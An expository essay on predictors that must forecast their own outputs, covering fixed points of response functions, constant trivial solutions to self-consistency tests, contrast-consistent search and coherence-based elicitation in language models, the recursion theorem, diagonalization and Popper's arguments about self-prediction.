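# Predictors that must forecast their own outputs: fixed points and trivial constant solutions

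## What it means to ask a predictor about itself

A predictor is any system that takes a question and returns an answer, such as a weather model, an election forecaster or a program that labels photographs. For most questions, the answer does not affect the thing being asked about. A forecast of rain, for example, does not change whether it rains. But when the question concerns the predictor's own behaviour, or something that reacts to that behaviour, whether the answer is correct depends partly on the answer itself. Philosophers have known sentences with this structure since the fourth century BC. Interest in predictors with this structure is more recent and comes partly from the theory of artificial agents. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent that is part of the world it models has to reason about itself as another physical system in that world.

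Take the simplest case, a predictor that can only answer yes or no, and put three questions to it:

- Is 7 prime?
- Will you answer yes to this question?
- Will you answer no to this question?

The correct answer to "Is 7 prime?" is yes, whatever the predictor answers. If the question is "Will you answer yes to this question?", either answer is correct, because the predictor makes its answer true by giving it. The predictor cannot correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?", because answering yes makes no the correct answer, and answering no makes yes the correct answer.

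For a given question, let f(a) be the answer that would be correct if the predictor answered a. The map f is the question's response function. A predictor that answers a is right exactly when a = f(a), which means that a is a fixed point of f.

| Question | f(yes) | f(no) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 prime? | yes | yes | one (yes) |
| Will you answer yes to this question? | yes | no | two (yes and no) |
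| Will you answer no to this question? | no | yes | none |

The only other possible response function with two answers gives "no" in both columns, as with "Is 8 prime?" Any yes/no question therefore has one of these four response functions once the rest of the world is held constant. A question is ordinary if its f is constant, self-confirming if more than one answer would be correct when given, and contrarian if no available answer would be correct when given.

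A question can be contrarian without mentioning the predictor. If a lamp is wired to light exactly when the predictor answers no, then "Will the lamp light?" has the same response function as "Will you answer no to this question?" A program can replace the lamp. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that, for deterministic predictors with a declared limit on their running time, a program can use the predictor's own code to make its prediction wrong.

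The loop can also run through another predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) has an example with two siblings, Max and Agnes, that can be restated as predictions. Suppose Max is asked whether Agnes will answer yes, Agnes is asked whether Max will answer no, and neither hears the other. Max is right exactly when their answers match, and Agnes is right exactly when they differ, so exactly one of them is always wrong. Neither sibling is asked about himself or herself, but following the dependence from Max to Agnes and back gives a map that swaps yes and no.

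### The truth-teller and the liar

Self-confirming and contrarian questions resemble two well-known sentences in logic, the truth-teller and the liar. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", comes out true if we suppose it is true and false if we suppose it is false. With the liar, "This sentence is not true", each supposition leads to its opposite. Both sentences refer to themselves but only the liar produces a contradiction, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) treats self-reference as insufficient for paradox. *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood* (Fitting, 1994) describes the contrast in terms that also apply to response functions, since the liar can be given no classical truth value and the truth-teller can be given any.

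(A warning about vocabulary. Logicians also describe the liar sentence itself as a fixed point, of the predicate "not true", because the sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is not true. That fixed point exists. What has no fixed point is the map on truth values that exchanges true and false, and this is the map that corresponds to f.)

Unlike the liar sentence, a question about a predictor's own answer has a definite truth value once the predictor answers. Suppose the predictor answers yes to "Will you answer no to this question?" The correct answer is then no, and any bystander can give it. Bogomolny's *An Impossible Machine* quotes a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan in which the question "Is no your answer to this question?" has a correct answer that everyone except the person addressed may be able to give. So a contrarian question involves no contradiction in the world,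 although the predictor makes a mistake it had no way to avoid.

Terry Wight, one of Bogomolny's readers, objected that the trap works only on someone who agrees to say nothing but yes or no. Someone else could reply "'No' is my answer to that question" and be right. This works only because the longer reply contains the word "no" while also affirming what the question was about. The reply no longer avoids the trap if every answer must be classified as yes or no.

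Suppose the predictor has a third option, to say nothing, and is asked again whether it will answer no. If it stays silent, it has not answered no, so the correct answer would have been no, which it did not give. Silence spares the predictor an error without making it right. The same problem arises with the liar paradox. An obvious way out of "This sentence is false" is to allow sentences that are neither true nor false, but "This sentence is not true" then brings the contradiction back, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is also not true. Behind both failures is an elementary fact that Yanofsky remarks on in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, that every set with at least two elements has a map to itself without a fixed point. (One such map arranges the elements in a ring and moves each to the next place.) Allowing more answers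 may make a particular question solvable, but some response function on the larger set of answers will again have no solution.

### Counting response functions

We can estimate how common each kind of question is by counting functions. With n possible answers, f picks one of n values for each answer, so there are n^n response functions. A function has no fixed point when it sends every answer to one of the n − 1 others, and (n − 1)^n functions do that. The share without a fixed point is therefore ((n − 1)/n)^n, or (1 − 1/n)^n, which grows with n and tends to 1/e, about 0.368.

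| Answers n | Response functions | Without a fixed point | Share | Share that are constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 0.30 | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 0.32 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,486,784,401 | 0.35 | 1 in a billion |

A randomly chosen function f has one fixed point on average, regardless of the number of possible answers, n. It sends each answer to itself with probability 1/n, so the expected number of fixed points is n × 1/n = 1. The actual number varies a good deal between functions. With ten answers, about 35 per cent of the functions have no fixed point, 39 per cent have one, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more.

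*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* derives the same share of contrarian cases and interprets it as a limit on self-knowledge. It concludes that, for any finite set of two or more outputs, at least a quarter of inputs defeat every possible model a system could have of itself. The arithmetic is correct even if the questions are not independent of one another, because the expected share of contrarian questions is the average of their individual chances. But the argument assumes that all response functions are equally likely, which is far from true of real questions. As the last column of the table shows, with ten possible answers this assumption makes ordinary questions, which predictors spend nearly all their time on, one in a billion. A list of questions about chemistry contains no contrarian ones, while someone with enough lamps could write a list made up entirely of them. The one-quarter figure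 therefore sets no minimum for the share of contrarian questions that an actual predictor will meet.

### Answers in the form of probabilities

So far the predictor has had to give one answer. Suppose it instead reports a probability p that some event will happen, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability after that report. A fixed point is now a report that is accurate after publication, so f(p) = p. For example, 30 per cent is a fixed point if the event has a 30 per cent chance once the predictor has announced that figure, whatever effect the announcement has.

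The lamp can be rebuilt to take a reported probability p as input and light with probability 1 − p. A report of 0.9 then gives it a 0.1 chance of lighting, and a report of 0 makes it certain to light. Like the original lamp, it responds in the opposite direction to the prediction, but p = 1 − p has a solution, p = 1/2, so a predictor that reports one half is right.

Like this formula, every continuous function f from the interval [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. (Continuous means, roughly, that a small change in the report makes only a small change in the probability.) To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that g(p) = 0 for some p in [0,1], and at that p, f(p) = p. On a graph, this is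 a point where the curve of f meets the diagonal of the unit square.

A predictor may have no correct report if the response function is discontinuous. Suppose a lamp is certain to light if the report is below 1/2 and certain to stay dark otherwise. Its response function is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upward. The function jumps over the diagonal, so no report is correct, including 1/2. If the response falls steeply but without a jump, there is a fixed point on the steep stretch.

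The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there may be more. When f(p) = p, every report from 0 to 1 is correct, which is the probabilistic version of "Will you answer yes to this question?" The S-shaped curve f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ has exactly three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1. The solution is unique if, for instance, the slope of f stays below 1, because f(p) − p then always decreases and can equal zero only once. The contrary lamp, whose response function slopes downward, meets this condition.

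The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the fixed point. The natural procedure is to try a report p, see what probability f(p) results, report that instead, and repeat. With the lamp that lights with probability 1 − p, a predictor that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and never settles. On the S-shaped curve the procedure does settle, but the result depends on the starting point: from 0.6 the reports rise towards 1, and from 0.4 they fall towards 0. Bisection is more reliable when the answer is a single probability. Each round evaluates f at the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half across which f(p) − p goes from positive to negative. Twenty rounds locate a fixed point to within a millionth. Both methods assume that somebody can tell the predictor what f(p) would be for reports it has not made. When the answer consists of many probabilities at once, bisection has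 no comparably fast substitute. Brouwer's general theorem still guarantees a fixed point, but computing it is PPAD-complete, as *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* notes, which means it is among the hardest of a family of problems that certainly have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it.

### No solution, too many solutions, empty solutions

A self-referential question can go wrong in three ways, and a cure for one of them often does nothing for the others.

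The equation may have no solution. In that case, no amount of knowledge or computing power will help the predictor answer correctly. Making a correct answer possible requires changing the question, the permitted answers, or how the world responds to those answers.

f may also have more than one fixed point, in which case the predictor can know f completely and still have no grounds for choosing one answer over another. Eldridge-Smith's *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox* calls the truth-teller a hypodox, something that accepted principles leave undetermined, whereas they determine a paradox in two incompatible ways. One could add the principle that sentences like the truth-teller are false because nothing makes them true, or that they are true because nothing makes them false, but either choice needs a justification. Fitting works out the mathematics of preferring falsehood, on the ground that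 the truth-teller has no evidence in its favour except itself, and observes that preferring truth leads to essentially the same structure. (His fixed points, which come from the philosopher Saul Kripke, assign truth values to all the sentences of a language at once, so the preference applies to the whole assignment rather than to a single answer.) Preferring falsehood doesn't resolve the liar, since a liar sentence that is false is thereby true.

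Like the truth-teller, a predictor with several fixed points has more than one consistent answer, so it needs a selection rule that determines which one it reports. The rule can be a deliberate policy, such as "when in doubt, answer no". It can also be a by-product of the procedure, like the starting value on the S-shaped curve, and then the designer may not realise there was a choice to make.

Finally, a solution may be uninformative. A box that prints "yes" in response to everything correctly answers "Will you answer yes to this question?" Such an answer is a trivial solution: it satisfies a = f(a) but carries no information about anything else. The number of solutions does not determine whether they are informative. For the lamp that lights with probability 1 − p, there is only one correct report, and a listener who hears it can still predict the lamp no better than by tossing a coin.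 If a bank's chance of failure depends on the published forecast according to the S-shaped curve, there are three solutions, and a depositor who heard either 0 or 1 would learn something useful about the bank. The box that always prints "yes" is also right about every question of the form "Will you answer yes to that other question?", whatever the other question is.

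## A predictor asked what it answers elsewhere: why constant answers pass

The box that always prints "yes" is right about its own answers to other questions. To see why, let P be a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same question, and let P(x) be its answer to question x. The self-question about x, written s(x), is "What does P answer to x?" Each self-question has its own self-question, so s(s(x)) asks what P answers to s(x), and so on without limit. When x is a yes/no question, "Will you answer yes to x?" can also serve as s(x), because the correct reply is the same as P(x).

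### The equation and its constant solutions

The correct answer to s(x) is by definition whatever P answers to x, which is P(x). The answer P actually gives to s(x) is P(s(x)). So P predicts itself correctly on every question exactly when

P(s(x)) = P(x) for all x.

The equation is little more than the definition of s in symbols, and it does not depend on whether P(x) is true. If P answers no when asked whether 7 is prime, the equation requires it to answer no to the self-question as well, because a yes would misreport P's own answer.

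Each of these self-questions is ordinary on its own, because once P's answer to x is fixed, the correct answer to s(x) does not depend on P's reply to s(x). The problem becomes circular when someone is still choosing all of P's answers, since changing some of them changes which others would be correct. The complete list of P's answers then replaces the single answer a in a = f(a).

Suppose P is a constant predictor, one that gives the same answer c to every question. Then P(s(x)) = c and P(x) = c, so the equation holds for every x. P can satisfy the equation without access to its own workings, and even without processing the question. Each available answer gives one such trivial solution.

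Chen, Phang and colleagues define essentially the same property for language models in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) and call it hypothetical consistency. They treat a prompt and a question about the model's response to that prompt as equivalent, and require equivalent responses to equivalent prompts. The algebra above does not assume this equivalence, which can fail when P is wrong. If P answers yes to "Is 9 prime?", the correct answer to that question is no, but the correct answer to the self-question is yes. A constant predictor satisfies both definitions. It also meets the broader requirement of equivalent responses to all equivalent prompts, because it responds identically to every prompt.

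### All the solutions

Any question x that is not a self-question, such as "Is 7 prime?", starts a chain x, s(x), s(s(x)) and so on. The equation requires P to give the same answer to every question in the chain. Separate chains never merge, because each self-question is about exactly one question. A designer can therefore satisfy the equation by choosing an answer for each starting question independently and repeating it along the chain. Every solution has this form on the questions in these chains.

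Some questions have no starting point behind them. "What do you answer to this question?" is its own self-question, so s(x) = x and the equation reduces to P(x) = P(x), which any answer satisfies. A question cannot achieve this by quoting itself in full, since the quotation would have to be as long as the text around it and the quotation together. It can describe itself instead. Yanofsky prints a version of the liar due to the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a phrase follows its own quotation, and the device carries over to questions:

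"preceded by its own quotation makes a question to which P answers what?" preceded by its own quotation makes a question to which P answers what?

If you put the quotation of the quoted phrase in front of the phrase itself, you get the same question back. Similarly, the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* prove that every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, can obtain its own description.

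Two questions can also refer to each other. If each of two cards reads "What do you answer to the question on the other card?", the equation requires the same answer to both but doesn't determine which answer. So each chain and each closed loop allows one free choice.

With 100 yes/no starting questions and no loops, 2^100 predictors (about 1.3 × 10^30) satisfy the equation. Exactly one of them answers all 100 starting questions correctly, and exactly two are constant. The constant predictors matter despite their rarity because they are easy to reach. A procedure that rewards only agreement among answers does not penalize them, and a network trained this way can end up giving the same output for every input, a failure known as collapse.

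In the accurate solution, the predictor answers ordinary questions as well as possible and answers each self-question by answering the question inside it. Asked "What does P answer to 'What does P answer to "Is 7 prime?"'", it removes two layers, reaches "Is 7 prime?" and answers yes. A question with k layers takes k steps plus the work of answering the innermost question. The equation holds because the predictor computes its answer to s(x) by computing its answer to x.

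This procedure ends whenever the nesting ends. If a question is its own self-question, removing a layer gives back the same question, so the procedure runs forever. The designer then has to add a rule for choosing an answer, such as "answer no if the question repeats", and any answer the rule picks will be consistent.

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained language models to predict their own behaviour, and speculates that they may do so by simulating their response and then extracting the property they were asked about. For example, one question asks for the second character of the model's response to "Near the summits of Mount". The model would first simulate its response, "Fuji", and then take the second character, "u".

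### A test with a hundred questions

Suppose a tester has 100 yes/no questions about the world, and the true answer to 60 of them is yes. A predictor that always says yes scores 60. For each question x, the tester then asks, "Will you answer yes to x?" The predictor says yes each time and does answer yes to each x, so it scores 100. A tester who saw only the second score might conclude that the predictor had excellent insight into itself.

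Next the tester asks "Will you answer no to x?" for each of the 100 questions. The predictor still answers yes and is wrong every time. A predictor that always answers no also scores 100 on the positive wording and 0 on the negated one. The two wordings always have opposite correct answers, so a predictor that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. On a test with equal numbers of each wording, every constant predictor scores 50 per cent.

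The idea extends to larger sets of answers. Let g map answers to answers, and consider a probe (a test question about P's own answers) whose correct answer is g(P(x)). If P always answers c, it passes only if c = g(c). If g has no fixed point, no such c exists, so a single probe is enough to rule out any constant predictor.

When g has a fixed point, a predictor that always gives that answer passes. For example, if the answers run from 0 to 10 and the probe asks for ten minus the answer, a predictor that always says 5 passes. If the answers are the digits 0 to 9, the probe "What is nine minus your answer to x?" works, because no digit equals nine minus itself. Yanofsky uses this map on digits in his account of Richard's paradox, which concerns descriptions of numbers.

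Several probes together can rule out every constant predictor, even if each probe alone misses one. If the possible answers are red, green and blue, a predictor that always answers blue passes a probe that swaps red and green, and one that always answers red passes a probe that swaps green and blue. No constant predictor passes both probes, because no colour is a fixed point of both swaps.

The second-character question from *Looking Inward* is safe from constant answers for a different reason. The correct reply is always a single character, which has no second character, so no fixed reply can correctly describe itself.

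Constant answers are harder to rule out when the predictor reports probabilities. The natural negation of a reported probability p is 1 − p, which has the fixed point 1/2, as with the lamp that lights with probability 1 − p. A predictor that always reports 1/2 therefore passes.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had to rule out the same constant solution. It introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for latent knowledge in a language model by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations, without labelled answers. The classifier assigns one probability to a question followed by "Yes" and another to the same question followed by "No", and training pushes the two to sum to one. This constraint relates a statement to its negation, whereas a probe relates a question to P's answer, but the algebra is the same. A classifier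 that always reports 1/2 would satisfy the constraint perfectly, so CCS adds a penalty for indecision, equal to the square of the smaller probability. The penalty is 1/4 on every question for that classifier and zero for one that reports 0 and 1.

### Arbitrary answers, faithfully reported

Negated probes catch constant predictors, but they don't catch a predictor that tosses a coin once for each of the 100 world questions, stores the results in a list, and consults the list whenever someone asks about its answers. Its reports about itself are all correct in both wordings, but its answers about the world are right about half the time.

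A simpler predictor doesn't need the list. It answers yes to every world question, yes to "Will you answer yes to x?" and no to "Will you answer no to x?" It has to recognise the wording of the probe, but its answers don't depend on x.

| Predictor | World questions | "Will you answer yes to x?" | "Will you answer no to x?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Says yes to world questions, reports faithfully | 60 | 100 | 100 |
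| Tosses a coin for each world question, reports faithfully | about 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers world questions correctly, says yes to every probe | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Answers world questions correctly, reports faithfully | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More complicated probes don't help. A tester might ask how many of the 100 questions the predictor will answer yes to, or whether it will answer questions 17 and 18 alike, but the coin-tossing predictor can work out the correct reply from its list. It can do this for any probe whose correct answer depends only on P's answers to the world questions, so all 2^100 possible lists can pass any collection of such probes. A probe about itself, such as "Will you answer no to this question?", doesn't help either, because accurate predictors also fail it.

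Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove the corresponding result for CCS. Let h be any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the "Yes" version of each question gets probability h and the "No" version gets 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is 0, so the penalty for indecision is also zero. Every way of dividing the questions in two therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, including the division by correct answer.

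CCS does have a small anchor, a requirement from outside the consistency condition. A classifier might separate true from false statements but have the labels reversed, so the method uses accuracy on labelled examples to decide which side counts as true. This is not enough to identify the truth, because with 100 questions the theorem gives 2^100 solutions, not just the truth and its exact reversal.

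The theorem shows that the bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and trained classifiers on the activity of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. A substantial number of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead learned to identify the appended word perfectly. In this case, the selection rule was a by-product of training and favoured the most prominent feature.

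### What an anchor adds

Questions about P's own answers cannot separate the accurate predictor from the coin-tosser, so the obvious alternative is to check its answers to ordinary questions against the truth. Checking P's answer to x fixes the whole chain that starts from x but leaves every other chain free. After P has passed this check on 90 of the 100 world questions, 2^10, or 1,024, consistent predictors remain, and only one of them is right about the other ten. To conclude that P is right about those ten as well, the tester has to assume that P treats unchecked questions like checked ones, as examiners assume students do.

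People can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but 60 per cent accurate on the test set, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Some definitions of consistency include an implicit anchor. Chen and colleagues also measure whether a model gives the same result for a long calculation when its own answer replaces an intermediate step. Suppose a model answers 7 for 2 × 3 and gives the same result for (2 × 3) + 3 as for 7 + 3. Its answers agree with one another, but it is inconsistent under Chen and colleagues' definition because the intermediate answer is wrong. The score therefore depends on both agreement and accuracy.

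One finding seems to contradict the claim that only an anchor can rule out constant answers. Wen and colleagues designed an algorithm, internal coherence maximization, that labels examples without human labels. It searches for labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label makes the labels highly predictable, so Wen and colleagues add logical rules, for instance that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

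(Taken literally, this rule excludes the label "true" throughout but not the label "false" throughout. Excluding both requires one claim in each pair to be true, which is reasonable for comparisons without ties. It is not reasonable for two proposed solutions to a maths problem, since both may be wrong.)

The algorithm had no labels to learn from, but it did as well as training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness. It reached 80 per cent on the blog posts.

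Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such results by treating the pretrained model as the anchor. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to a set of answers, so which answers are coherent depends on what the model has already learned. In their toy example, a model assigns a 30 per cent probability to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and splits the other 70 per cent equally among four combinations without mayonnaise. Choosing mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent answer, although mayonnaise is not the most likely sauce for either food.

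On this view, the search for agreement draws out information the model learned in pretraining. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this explanation. They defined the better poem in each comparison as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better. Nothing the model had learned about good poetry pointed to that rule, and the algorithm did no better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the original model's influence could matter during the search. They had a small language model repeatedly revise its answers to sets of 100 school maths problems based on its other answers. Preliminary runs that relied only on the latest answers were unstable and occasionally collapsed, so they drew half of the revisions from the model's initial context. With that change, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent in the best setting. Their theoretical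 guarantee is weaker than this result, since it concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Does a constant predictor know itself?

One could object that the always-yes predictor deserves its perfect score on "Will you answer yes to x?" If self-knowledge means being right about oneself, this predictor has it, even though there is very little to know about it. Its zero on the negated probes doesn't settle the matter, because the lazier predictor in the table answers questions about the world just as simply and reports its behaviour correctly in both wordings.

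The objection is correct that the reports are accurate, but their accuracy doesn't help the asker. Most people who ask what a predictor would say about x want to learn about x, so the report is only as useful to them as the answer it describes. The always-yes predictor gives the same answer to the 60 questions where yes is true and the 40 where it is false, so its answer doesn't help them tell which group x belongs to. Other askers may want to anticipate the predictor's behaviour. The first report might be news to them, but once they know that it always answers yes, they can predict the remaining reports themselves.

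An inaccurate predictor can also be useful. A predictor that gets all 100 world questions wrong scores 0, but anyone who notices the pattern can reverse its answers and get all 100 right. Its faithful reports about itself are just as useful. The always-yes predictor scores 60 but provides no comparable information, so a score on the world questions means little unless it is compared with the score of the best constant answer.

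A predictor can be right about itself by luck or because its reports depend on its behaviour. Suppose an engineer changes a predictor's answer to one question from yes to no, then asks the self-question again. A predictor that answers self-questions by answering the question inside them will change its report to match. The always-yes box will still say yes and will now be wrong. *Looking Inward* claims to have found that language models' self-reports could still match their behaviour after it changed. The coin-tossing predictor would also pass this test, since its reports follow its list, but an asker would still learn nothing from them about whether 7 is prime.

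## Programs that simulate or prove their own output

A predictor program that answers "What do you answer to x?" by working out its answer to x needs access to its own code. But it can't contain a full copy of that code, just as a question can't quote itself in full.

### How a program obtains its own code

The solution is to store a recipe for rebuilding the code instead of the code itself. The University of Waterloo notes do this in two lines of Python:

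```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template's own text belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. Quine's sentence works the same way, by applying a phrase to its own quotation.

A program can do more with its own code than print it. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, the code of some program and an ordinary input w. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, in his recursion theorem, that there is always a program R that does on every w what A does when given R's code and w. A programmer can therefore refer to "my own code" anywhere in a program, as if the code were already in memory.

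Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a short proof. Let F be a program that takes the code of any program M and outputs the code of a new program with two instructions:

1. Run M on M's own code and call the result r.
2. Run A on r and w.

Let R be the program that F outputs when given its own code as input. R's first instruction runs F on F's code, which outputs R, so r is the code of R. The second instruction then runs A on R's code and w, as required.

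This theorem lets us state a question such as "Will you answer yes to this question?" exactly, because "you" refers to a particular piece of text. A version for two programs, which Fenner credits to Smullyan, gives each program the code of both, so Max and Agnes could also be programs.

### A program that runs itself to find out

The most direct way for a program to predict its own output is to run itself. Fenner asks, as an exercise, what a program R does if its only instruction, on input w, is to run R on input w.

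R never halts. Suppose it halted after t steps. R needs at least one step to obtain its own code, and it then has to carry out the inner run, which also takes t steps. The whole run would therefore take at least t + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption.

In another of Fenner's exercises, the program runs itself and then gives the opposite answer. The same step-counting argument proves that this program never halts either. There is also a logical reason, since neither answer would be consistent. The plain self-simulator never halts even though either answer would be consistent.

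Plain self-simulation corresponds to the equation P(x) = P(x), which every predictor satisfies, including constant ones. Programs can fail to answer, so the solutions also include partial functions, which may have no output for some inputs. The least solution is the function that is defined nowhere, because every other solution extends it.

Kleene's method for finding a least solution starts from the function defined nowhere, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, reads off what the left-hand side then gives, and repeats. Fenner's program for factorials shows the method at work. Its equations are P(0) = 1 and P(n) = n × P(n − 1). The first round gives P(0) = 1, the second adds P(1) = 1, the third adds P(2) = 2, and every number gets its value eventually. With P(x) = P(x), the first round adds nothing, and neither does any later one. (The same preference for the least solution can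 serve as a selection rule when answers are sets.)

In a related theorem, Fenner proves that, for every computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. This holds even when the transformation adds an instruction to reverse the program's answer. In that case, the program is one that never answers, so there is nothing to reverse.

When the predictor stayed silent in reply to "Will you answer no to this question?", a bystander could observe the silence and conclude that the correct answer was no. But a program in an endless run has no general way of detecting that it is in one, so it can't base an answer on that fact.

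### Stopping the regress at a fixed depth

A programmer can force the self-simulator to halt by giving it a counter. The program at depth d runs a copy of itself at depth d − 1, gets its answer a, and returns f(a), the answer that would be correct if the program output a. The copy at depth 0 returns a default value c without simulating anything. A program that starts at depth d therefore returns f applied d times to c.

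On an ordinary question, one level of simulation is enough, because f gives the correct answer whatever the default was. On a pure self-confirming question, f(a) = a, so the program returns the default c at every depth. This answer is correct, but it is just a constant the programmer chose. On a yes/no contrarian question, each level reverses the answer. If the default is no, the program answers no at even depths and yes at odd depths, and it is wrong at every depth.

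Probabilities can work out better. Suppose that an event has probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p once the predictor has reported p. The fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. With a default of 0, the reports are:

| Depth | Report | Probability after that report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.5813 | 0.5906 |
| 10 | 0.5994 | 0.5997 |

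Each level halves the distance to 0.6, because f has slope 0.5. The distance starts at 0.6, so at depth d it is 0.6 × 0.5^d, which is below 0.001 after ten levels but never reaches zero. The program at depth 10 works out what would happen after the report of a program at depth 9, but then publishes a slightly different report.

In this example, the default hardly matters at large depths. A default of 1 gives 1, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.6 from above. But on the S-shaped curve from the bank example, the default decides the result, as the starting value did earlier. If a programmer chose 0 as a harmless placeholder, the program would declare the bank safe and turn out to be right. Changing the default to 1 would make the program's forecast bring the bank down.

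The default can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a predictor models the world in detail, including itself, and crashes when it runs out of memory. If it estimates its own memory correctly, it tries to simulate a copy as large as itself, and the outermost program is likely to crash first. If it underestimates its memory, it simulates a smaller copy, which also underestimates its memory and simulates a still smaller one, until the innermost copy crashes. The copy one level up then predicts what people will do when no forecast appears. The next copy up predicts what they will do after hearing that prediction, and so on to the top.

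This is truncated self-simulation with a crash in place of the default. Whether each layer brings the forecast closer to a fixed point depends on f. It does when f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. On a yes/no contrarian question, however, each additional copy that fits into memory flips the forecast, so installing more memory could reverse it.

Deep nesting can also be slow. If each copy runs the next one inside an interpreter that is ten times slower than running the code directly, the innermost of ten nested copies runs ten billion times slower. A programmer can avoid this by using an ordinary function call with a counter, but only if they set up the nesting deliberately.

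### A program that does the opposite

So far, the program has only tried to predict itself. Could one program predict all programs? Suppose D is a candidate. Given the code of any program and an input, D always halts and predicts whether that program will output yes or no. The diagonal argument finds a program that D gets wrong:

1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that begins by obtaining its own code.
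2. R runs D on that code and on its own input w. D always halts, so R receives a prediction.
3. R outputs the opposite of the prediction.
4. D is therefore wrong about R, whatever w is.

The argument does not depend on how D works or how fast it is. It still holds if we ask D only about programs that always halt, because R always halts.

The name "diagonalization" comes from another version of the proof. The Waterloo notes use an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code. Each cell shows whether the row's program accepts the column's code as input. Reversing the entries on the diagonal gives a row that differs from every row in the table. Yanofsky notes that the reversed entries don't have to lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. He then asks, without answering, whether self-reference plays a role in results of this kind.

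The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because no single program defeats every predictor. R is built to defeat D in particular, and a second program that runs D and reverses its prediction is always right about R. A different program defeats that second one.

A predictor that is allowed not to answer can also avoid all errors by running the program and reporting its output. The predictor is right about every program that produces an output, and it runs forever if the program never halts.

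R also needs time to run D. If D has a time limit of an hour, it can run any program that finishes comfortably within the hour and so predict its output correctly, but R will not be one of those programs.

The theorem also does not prevent a predictor from being right about itself. A predictor that always answers yes, for example, correctly predicts its own output. The program that defeats this predictor runs it, receives yes and outputs no, so that program always outputs no. Almost any improvement to the predictor would let it predict this program correctly.

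Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to derive a limit on self-assessment from results of this kind. He considers an agent that forecasts a chaotic system. A small measurement error ε grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which nearby paths separate, so it passes a tolerance δ no later than time (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)). If λ is 1 per day, C is 1 and the tolerance is a thousand times the measurement error, the error passes the tolerance within about seven days.

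Ganguly claims that no agent can compute its own forecasting horizon in every such environment. He only sketches the proof, and he asserts its link to the halting problem without constructing an environment that would establish it. Even if the claim holds, an agent that knows a system's λ and C can still calculate this upper limit.

### Popper's machines

In his 1950 paper "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", Karl Popper tried to show that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if physics is classical. The paper expands a talk he gave in November 1948, according to the Online Archive of California.

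Two of his three arguments are that a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot contain enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. The second claim needs care, because the recursion theorem shows that a program can contain a complete description of its own code. A complete and current record of everything in the machine's memory is harder to keep, because the record is itself in memory and every entry changes what has to be recorded. The arguments are therefore strongest against a machine that tries to forecast everything it will do. A pocket calculator about to add 2 and 2 needs no such record to forecast that it will display 4.

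Popper's remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Popper imagined asking the machine whether it will be able, at some later time, to answer a question about whether the information it then holds is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency. Popper concluded that the machine cannot predict whether it will have an answer at that later time.

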